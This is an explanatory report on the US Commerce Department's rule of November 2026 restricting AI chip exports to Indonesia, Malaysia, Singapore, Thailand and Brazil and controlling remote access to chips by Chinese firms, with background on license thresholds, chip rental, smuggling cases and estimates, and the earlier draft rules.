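# The November 2026 US rule on AI chip exports to Southeast Asia

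## What did the Commerce Department do, and how do its chip controls work?

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips, the processors that data centers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022. The new rule concerns chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, that Chinese companies can use without importing them.

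The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. The Information had reported in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, citing two unnamed sources, that the department was finishing such a rule. The rule's five-country license requirement means that companies need a US license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in the US. Its remote-access control requires a license to send such chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the exporter knows that the data center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also narrows the ways chip factories can show that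 a customer's design falls outside the controls, and it deletes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing that the government never enforced.

The rule is an interim final rule, which binds companies at once and takes public comment afterwards. The comment period runs to January 19, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Wall Street Journal called it a "new proposed rule" in a passage that Political Wire quoted in *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) on the day the rule was released. A proposed rule has no legal force until the agency finalizes it.

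The rule concerns "super intelligence" (SI) chips and hardly mentions AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, replaces the term "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" in new official documents as far as the law permits. SI has the same legal meaning as AI, which a federal statute defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. The rule does not use the term in researchers' usual sense of "superintelligence", a system far more capable than any human. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip. The order leaves older regulations as they were, so US export law now uses both terms.

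### Who needs a license, and when

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS normally drafts its own rules, but in its announcement of this one, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with the writing.

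Most goods that leave the United States fall under the EAR and need no license. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a classification number. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Some servers are listed under other numbers, for instance because they also perform encryption, and a ".z" at the end of the number shows that they contain advanced chips.

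To see whether an item needs a license, an exporter looks up its number and checks it against the destination country. Separate rules can require a license because of the user or the use, even where the destination alone would not. The November 2026 rule uses both kinds of control. BIS added the five countries to the destinations for which advanced chips need a license. The remote-access control is an "end-use" control, which depends on what a data center does with the chips and applies wherever the data center is located.

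A company that needs a license applies to BIS before the shipment. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, and then approves the application, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. It usually announces in advance how it is inclined to decide. Under a "presumption of denial," most applicants can expect a refusal. BIS has chosen case-by-case review for the remote-access control, which leaves the outcome open.

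The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) continue to apply after an item has left the United States, so a single server can need a license at three points. If an American supplier ships a rack of AI servers from California to a distributor in Singapore, that is an export. If the distributor sends the rack on to a data center in Malaysia, that is a reexport. If the data center's owner later sells the rack to another Malaysian company, or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. At each point, whoever ships, sells or repurposes the rack has to check whether they need a license, even if they are not American and never dealt with the American supplier.

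### Why the rules apply to chips from Taiwan

This example starts in California, but most shipments of advanced AI chips do not. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its chips in the United States, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan. Asian manufacturers then assemble many of them into servers, which reach buyers without entering the United States.

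US law applies to these chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It is also subject to the EAR if the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is itself the direct product of such technology or software. The second condition matters most for chips because leading chip factories depend on American machines to etch, deposit thin layers of material and inspect the results. Chip designers also depend on American design software. In practice, the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip on the market.

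BIS wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing in October 2022. Besides the condition about production, this version requires that the chip be powerful enough to fall under the controls and be going to a destination the version covers. At first the destination that mattered was China. BIS widened the list in 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule then extended it to the whole world. Morrison Foerster points out that the November 2026 rule keeps this worldwide scope while deleting most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. The five-country license requirement depends heavily on that scope, because without it a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a Malaysian-owned data center could have fallen outside US jurisdiction.

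The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the same method for other goods. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended it to foreign-made chipmaking machines. Foreign companies generally comply because BIS can fine them and add them to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Being listed would cut a chip factory off from the American equipment and spare parts it needs.

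A factory also has to know whether the chips it makes are controlled. A manufacturer in Taiwan that receives a design from a little-known company may have no reliable way to tell whether the finished chip will go into an AI data center. Since January 2025, factories have had to presume that chips made with the most advanced processes are controlled AI chips, unless the designer has approved status or the factory can show otherwise in one of several ways. The November 2026 rule removes some of these options when the designer or its parent company is in a country for which AI chips need a license. This change affects the design of new chips and has little to do with sales of Nvidia's chips.

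### How BIS decides which chips are too powerful

The present limits go back to October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that covered advanced computing chips and computers that contain them. The rule also covered semiconductor manufacturing, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Before the rule, a Chinese company could buy Nvidia's best data-center chip without a license, as long as neither the company nor the intended use was on a restricted list.

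Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license if it had computing power of at least 4,800 on the scale BIS uses today and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Fast connections matter because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. But Nvidia easily avoided the second condition by making versions of its A100 and H100 chips for China with slower connections. These versions, the A800 and H800, had nearly the same computing power for AI work and were legal to sell.

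BIS closed this route on October 17, 2023. It dropped the condition about connections and based the limits on computing power alone, in rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security described as reinforcing the controls of 2022. The measure of computing power is total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation**

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip calculates with. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and halving their length typically doubles a chip's speed. The effect of a limit on speed alone would therefore depend on which bit length the manufacturer chose to advertise. Multiplying the speed by the bit length largely removes this problem. The formula in the regulation has an extra factor of two but gives the same result, because BIS counts a multiplication and the addition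 that follows it as one step, whereas manufacturers count them as two operations.

A chip can handle several formats, and its TPP is the highest value that it reaches in any of them. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and became the standard chip for training AI models, has roughly these values in its most powerful version:

| Format | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | Product |
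|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The H100 thus has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data, but BIS doesn't count them.

Under the 2023 rule, a chip needs a license for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. The limit applies to all chips, including those marketed for gaming computers, although BIS made some gaming chips eligible for a license exception. Because a buyer could try to get around a per-chip limit by combining many smaller chips, BIS also tests data-center chips for "performance density", which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data-center chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density is 5.92 or more. The H100, with an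 area of 814 square millimeters, has a density of about 19. A lower category covers data-center chips with less density or less processing power, and BIS allowed some exceptions for these too, after notice.

The limits determine which chips need a license, but they don't forbid sales. An administration can change how BIS treats license applications without changing the formula. In 2022, BIS began with a presumption of denial for China.

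BIS also adds up TPP across many chips in its remote-access control, using the total available to Chinese customers to determine whether the amount of computing power is "significant".

### Countries and headquarters

The EAR sort countries into groups, three of which matter for chips. Country Group D:1 contains countries that raise US national security concerns, and D:4 contains those that raise concerns about missile technology. D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, of which there are more than 20, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A country can belong to several groups, as China does. The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China, and the chip rules treat Macau like the D:5 countries.

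In October 2023 BIS extended the license requirement for advanced chips beyond China to all the countries in the three groups except a few close partners, such as Israel. The new countries included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were in D:4 and had large plans for data centers, and Vietnam, which was then in D:1. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were in none of the three groups.

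In 2023, BIS added a test based on the company receiving the chips, because a Chinese company could have easily avoided a rule based only on destination by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad. An advanced chip needs a license for any destination if the company receiving it, or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership), has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. If a Beijing company owns a Hong Kong holding company that owns a data-center business in Kuala Lumpur, a shipment to that business needs a license, just as a shipment to Beijing would.

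The test is based on where a company has its headquarters. The nationality of its founders and managers and the source of its money do not determine the result. A company with headquarters in Singapore and no parent company does not meet the test, even if all its customers are Chinese.

The new remote-access control applies the same test to a data center's customers. It covers a data center "wherever located", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security, if enough of its computing power goes to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the arms-embargoed countries. Johnson describes the control as a restriction on data centers in those countries, but these already needed a license.

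### What the controls did not cover before November 2026

By the end of 2023, a Chinese company needed a license to bring an H100 into China, and its subsidiary in Malaysia needed one to receive an H100 there. But a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners didn't need a license, so it could buy as many H100s as it could pay for and rent them to the Chinese company, whose engineers could train a model on them from Beijing.

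Renting the chips did not require a license either. Export controls apply to the movement of goods, software and technology, and a chip used over a network stays where it is. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS told a company that providing computing capacity is a service, and that the service itself is not subject to the EAR. There were exceptions for knowing support of certain military and weapons programs, but not for ordinary commercial training of AI models. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), an explainer from the Singaporean broadcaster, calls this a loophole. Renting did undercut the purpose of the controls, but the regulations had long allowed most of what the Chinese customers were doing.

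The lack of a license requirement for most of Southeast Asia also made it easier to divert chips to China illegally. When a shipment needs a license, BIS can ask before it leaves who the buyer is, where the chips will be installed and who will use them. Shipments to Malaysia or Singapore usually needed no license, so the seller alone judged whether the buyer was genuine. If the buyer then sent the servers on to China, BIS would learn of it only afterwards, if at all. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the new license requirement is meant to reduce this diversion. The remote-access control deals with chips that stay in the data center where the seller delivered them.

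## How do Chinese companies get American AI chips through Southeast Asia?

Before November 2026, Chinese companies got access to American AI chips through Southeast Asia in two ways. Some bought diverted chips, which a company in the region had ordered and someone had then smuggled into China. Others rented chips that stayed in a data center in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia, which was generally legal. One supplier can do both. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rented Nvidia servers to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling, which it denies.

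### Who buys, owns and uses the chips

A diversion usually starts when a company in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand orders servers from a manufacturer and says it will use them itself. Until the November 2026 rule, shipping the servers to that company usually required no US license. The company then passes them to brokers, who ship them to a customer in China. This second shipment is a reexport and requires a license, but nobody involved applies for one. If the people who place or fill the order already know that the servers are going to China, the first shipment also breaks US law.

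The customer in China may not be breaking Chinese law. China does not prohibit the sale of chips that the US controls, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. Malaysia, however, has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips since July 14, 2025, and exporters must notify the government at least 30 days ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). A broker who secretly sends servers containing these chips from Malaysia to China therefore breaks both American and Malaysian law.

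When a Chinese company rents chips, a cloud company headquartered outside China buys the servers and installs them in its own data center or in space it leases in someone else's. The Chinese company pays for computing time or reserves a whole cluster. This was generally legal because the US license requirement depended on who owned the chips, not who rented them.

### Why the data centers are there

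Most of Malaysia's recent growth in data centers has been in Johor, the state closest to Singapore and connected to it by a causeway about a kilometer long. Singapore is a hub for banks, cloud companies and undersea data cables, but it has little land and imports the gas for nearly all of its electricity. Its government largely stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022. Developers who wanted to serve customers in Singapore found cheaper land and more power in Johor, where the extra distance hardly slows a connection. AI models do not have to be trained near their users, so for training, the land, the power and the legal supply of chips mattered more than being close to Singapore.

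Malaysia's trade minister said on November 4, 2026, that the country has 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). That figure must include a great deal of capacity that operators have reserved or planned but not yet built, because all of Peninsular Malaysia drew roughly 20,000 megawatts at its peak in 2024. Singapore, by comparison, had about 1,400 megawatts of data centers in 2024.

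The investment figures also cover planned projects, which can still shrink or fail. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 86 data center and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about 39 billion Singapore dollars), or 35.2% of all the investment it approved.

It is uncertain how much of this capacity is for Chinese customers. A Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that operators may have signed up for large amounts of electricity before they needed it, with half of that capacity reserved for Chinese clients. The source said a fixed power price could be worth more to the operator than the penalty for not using the power. This is one unnamed person's account, and the "half" refers to future capacity, not to the share of Malaysia's data centers that Chinese companies were using.

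Chinese companies also had reasons to build in the region that were unrelated to export controls. Chen Jingwei, a data center expert quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, says they came both to meet strong local demand from e-commerce and to get around the US ban. In 2026 Thailand approved an 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) project by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to add servers there. The cloud businesses of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also operate in Thailand. Such companies do much of their computing for local users' video, shopping and payments, and ordinary processors can handle a large part of that work. ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, so it already needed a US license to install its own advanced chips in Thailand. The size of its investment therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many of those chips it uses.

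American companies have been building in the same places. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026), a New York Times article that a Brazilian outlet republished, describes American and Chinese technology giants investing billions of dollars in Malaysian data centers. Across all industries, the US was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion of approved investment, compared with about RM38 billion from China.

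### What Chinese developers did with rented chips

The most detailed public account of renting chips is a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Fortune (2025). According to the report, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, used the data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers, and planned to take the models home. Only data and software had to cross the border. Malaysia's government said in June 2025 that it was checking the report.

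The customer's nationality mattered little in this case. The Chinese company first rented the servers through a subsidiary registered in Singapore, Tom's Hardware reported. When Singapore began to look more closely at exports of AI technology, the Malaysian data center company asked its client to register a business in Malaysia instead. Neither registration affected who owned the chips, so neither made a US license necessary.

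Reports seldom name the Chinese developers, though the Financial Times identified Alibaba as a customer of Megaspeed. Reuters, in *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), reported that Chinese companies had used data centers in Thailand and Malaysia to train AI models. It also reported that, while the Commerce Department was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies used.

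On November 12, 2026, four days before BIS released the new rule, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia computing power abroad because they expected tighter restrictions. The report came from Reuters and relied on three unnamed people. Rental contracts are private, and cloud companies did not have to report them to BIS, so most public information about renting comes from sources like these.

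### What the trade records show

Diverted chips have to cross borders, and customs records show a sudden rise in shipments to Malaysia in early 2025. Taiwan exported $2.4 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $161 million in March 2024, according to TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reports that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024.

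These figures count what companies declared, and the customs codes are too broad to separate AI servers from cheap laptops on their own, as Tom's Hardware pointed out about similar data. A country building many data centers will also import many chips, so the rise does not show that any of the chips went on to China.

Nvidia's accounts are even less useful for this purpose because the company reports revenue by where it bills customers and does not have to disclose where the chips go. US lawmakers have asked why so much of its revenue comes from Singapore when so few chips arrive there. Officials from Singapore and Nvidia answered that many customers just have their bills sent there (Taipei Times, 2025).

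A better test is to compare what one country says it sent with what another says it received. Juniewicz did this for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers would produce this kind of gap if they hid shipments from Malaysian customs but had no reason to hide them from Chinese customs. Juniewicz infers the $3 billion of smuggling from the difference between the two recorded totals.

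Customs records from two countries rarely agree, even when nobody is smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give one reason in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. China records the country where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records the country it ships them to. A server made in Taiwan and sent through Malaysia by a broker can therefore appear in Chinese records as Taiwanese. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. If that larger gap includes many smuggled servers, Juniewicz's comparison for Malaysia misses them.

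Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also calculated the average value of servers shipped from Malaysia and Indonesia. It was $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far more than an ordinary server costs. They estimate that the trade is worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. The prices are good evidence that many of these servers contain AI chips, but they don't show which chips or whether anyone had a license. Since December 2025, the US has allowed some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, but these could account for only a small part of the money. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under US licenses. At roughly $30,000 each, they would be worth about $1.2 billion.

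*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reached a much lower figure by counting only shipments whose records explicitly mention restricted Nvidia chips. Kondi, of C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 such shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. They went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Kondi writes that the findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

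Malaysia's seizures suggest why. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport stopped 72 AI servers worth $13 million that were declared as computer components, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). In October, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) described a similar interception of servers falsely declared as electric components. Each seizure was worth nearly as much as all the shipments in Kondi's count, and a search for the names of restricted chips would have missed both.

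### The criminal cases

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. Gregory Allen, an analyst who testified before the House science committee in 2025, said there was no public evidence of it before then, but that industry sources described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. In mid-2024, journalists at The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. To deceive inspectors, some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had sent to China and attached them to other servers, which they could show to a visitor.

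The largest prosecution so far concerns Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs to China in servers. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Supermicro's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Fortune (2026) reported that the servers contained H200 chips and the newer B200. The authorities arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself.

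According to the US Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers from Supermicro as if the company needed them itself. In Epoch AI's reading of the indictment, it remains uncertain how much of the $2.5 billion in servers went to China. Prosecutors state explicitly that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Of the rest, they say that the company could not have stored or used so many servers and that most went to China.

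The indictment does not name the Southeast Asian company. Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, identifies it as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald points out that servers worth $2.5 billion would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A supplier or export official who made this comparison would have had strong reason to ask where the servers were going.

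In Singapore's main case, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in early 2025 for allegedly lying about the final destination of servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand*. The servers may have contained advanced Nvidia chips. Because the alleged crime is the lie, prosecutors should not have to prove that the chips reached China. Malaysia said in March 2025 that its own investigation had found no evidence of such shipments, Taipei Times (2025) reported. Nobody has accused Nvidia of wrongdoing in the case.

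One of the accused is the chief executive of Aperia, which was among Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI estimates that the allegations against Aperia involve about 10,000 H100s, worth $250 million, and that those against Li Ming, another of the accused, involve about 5,600, worth $140 million.

The other American cases are much smaller. Epoch AI lists about 1,600 H100s in a case against ALX Solutions, a California company, and 400 older A100s in a case against Janford Realtor, a Florida company that did no real estate business despite its name. US prosecutors say the people behind both companies sent chips through Malaysia. The best-supported figure comes from the case of another company, Hao Global, in which a plea deal states that 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. Most of the remaining figures are still allegations.

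Some evidence also comes from inside China. Two Chinese companies installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Kondi found procurement records showing that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Grunewald writes that Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, and that the servers belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, a developer that rents its chips can still depend on smuggling.

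### How many chips have reached China

Nobody can count the smuggled chips directly, so researchers have built models to estimate the number. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS 2025). The listings that gave the seller's stock averaged around 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although the researchers warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. They combined the data with press reports to estimate how many chips smugglers had moved in 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

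Epoch AI's April 2026 model estimates the same quantity in two ways. One starts with court cases and press investigations, which together allege that about 157,000 chips were diverted or disappeared. Epoch AI lowers this number to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diversion is detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. For example, if the known cases came to 130,000 chips after the reductions, the total would be 520,000 at a 25% detection rate, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%.

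The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers on China's black market by the number of chips each sells, then adds chips that buyers import without going through a dealer. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

The models give these numbers of smuggled chips, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
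|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years | | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

The similarity of the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its black-market model from CNAS. An error in CNAS's assumptions about sellers would affect all three.

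Many of the smuggled chips are more powerful than an H100, so Epoch AI also converts its total into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. It estimates 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, enough electricity to run very roughly a million H100s. Its figure is more recent, but outsiders can't easily check it because it relies partly on private data that the firm sells to subscribers.

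All of these totals cover smuggling into China from anywhere in the world. Southeast Asia's share is probably large. The four biggest cases in Epoch AI's list (Supermicro, Megaspeed, Aperia and Li Ming) all involve companies or shipments in the region, and together they account for about 95% of the list's computing power. But Supermicro and Megaspeed alone make up almost 90%, and the evidence about Megaspeed is disputed. Epoch AI counts 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips as possibly missing but says it is possible that none went to China, and Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of the company's chips. Investigators have also concentrated on Southeast Asia, so they may have missed smuggling elsewhere. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of reexported chips is the United States.

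Epoch AI's estimate leaves out rented chips. Grunewald includes them and concludes that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of Chinese companies' AI computing power.

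## How did the drafts become a rule?

The November 2026 rule combines two measures that the Trump administration first drafted separately. A draft of July 2025 would have required licenses for AI chips bound for Malaysia and Thailand, and a draft of August 2026 dealt with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Between these drafts, the administration planned to require licenses worldwide, but it dropped the plan about a week after the press learned of it. All three followed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

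### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. The rule required a license by default to export advanced chips to any country. It sorted countries into three tiers, which determined how hard a license was to get and whether a company could export without one.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. Companies based in these countries could receive chips there without a license or a cap, as long as they signed a certificate about how they would use the chips. The existing near-ban continued for the bottom tier, which consisted of Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5.

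The middle tier included all other countries, well over a hundred, among them Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Each had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Beyond that, BIS would refuse licenses by default. A government could double its country's quota by signing a security agreement with the United States.

The quota would have been tight for Malaysia, which imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that would buy about 215,000 chips, more than four times the three-year quota. But the customs figure includes other kinds of GPU, and many of the chips could have come in outside the quota. Large cloud companies from the top tier could apply for a status that let them put up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025)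 also exempted small orders from the quota, letting a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a license.

The AI Diffusion Rule addressed chip rental only for training the largest models. It controlled exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, for unpublished models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Buyers in the top tier had to promise not to rent their chips to companies from outside the tier for training such models. BIS also told cloud companies to treat a customer from outside the top tier who wanted to train one as a red flag, because the customer might then take the weights abroad without a license.

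Chinese developers were working far below that limit. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the limit. A Chinese company training a model of this size could have kept renting chips in the region, as long as the quotas left enough available. The November 2026 rule drops the control on weights and is based on the amount of rented computing power instead.

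### Why the government never enforced it

Chip companies and many of the countries subject to the quotas objected to them. The tiers split the European Union, placing 17 of its 27 members in the middle tier. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The agency argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. President Trump was in the Gulf that week to announce large data center projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both middle-tier countries.

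BIS still tried to limit some remote access. On the same day, it warned exporters that they might need a license if they knew a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. The warning didn't cover ordinary commercial training.

An agency can remove a regulation only by publishing another one, and BIS did not do so for 18 months. The worldwide license requirement therefore stayed in the printed regulations while exporters shipped without licenses. According to Morrison Foerster, companies also could not tell whether the parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that had written older BIS guidance into law still applied.

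The November 2026 rule deletes most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps a few pieces. License requirements go back to the 2023 country list, to which BIS has added the five countries. The rule keeps an exception for manufacturing, which lets private companies send advanced chips abroad for development, production or storage if the final customers are not in or from a D:5 country or Macau. Without this exception, a chip designer could need a license just to have its chips packaged in Malaysia.

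### The draft for Malaysia and Thailand

The replacement that BIS had promised began as a much smaller measure. Bloomberg's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025) reported on July 4, 2025, that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand. The rule was meant to stop smugglers from buying chips there and sending them on to China. It would also have given BIS a say over which data centers received chips, although Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia were not its main target.

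According to press accounts, the draft would also have formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have let companies from the US and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping to Malaysia and Thailand without a license for some months after publication. It would also have included exemptions for manufacturing, since many chip companies package and test their chips in the region.

The administration never issued this rule and did not publicly explain why. Ten days after Bloomberg's report, Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement for exports of American AI chips, which met part of the American complaint and may have made the rule less urgent. Both countries were also negotiating with Washington over tariffs, which may have made the rule less convenient. There is no direct evidence that either factor decided the matter.

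The draft also went against the direction of US policy that summer. In the same month, the administration told Nvidia that it would allow sales to China of the H20, a chip with reduced performance. It later allowed some sales of the more powerful H200 and wrote a rule for them in January 2026. Officials willing to license chips for China itself would have had some trouble explaining a new restriction on Thailand. The two policies are compatible, though, because BIS can see who is getting the chips when it licenses a sale, but not when they are smuggled.

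### The draft for licenses worldwide

In March 2026 the Commerce Department returned to the idea of requiring export licenses worldwide. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that officials had drafted regulations under which companies would need US permission for virtually all AI chip exports. Bloomberg cautioned that the draft could still change substantially or never be issued.

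This draft differed from the AI Diffusion Rule in what it asked about a shipment. The Biden administration had sorted countries into tiers, whereas the new draft, as the press described it, sorted orders by size:

- For up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, BIS would do a fairly simple review, with some exemptions.
- For larger clusters, the buyer would need clearance in advance and might have to disclose its business or admit American inspectors.
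- For more than 200,000 chips owned by one company in one country, the buyer's government would have to make security commitments and invest in American AI.

This kind of approach would have given the US government leverage whenever another country wanted a very large data center. It would also have required licenses for chip exports to close allies, which the AI Diffusion Rule had largely exempted.

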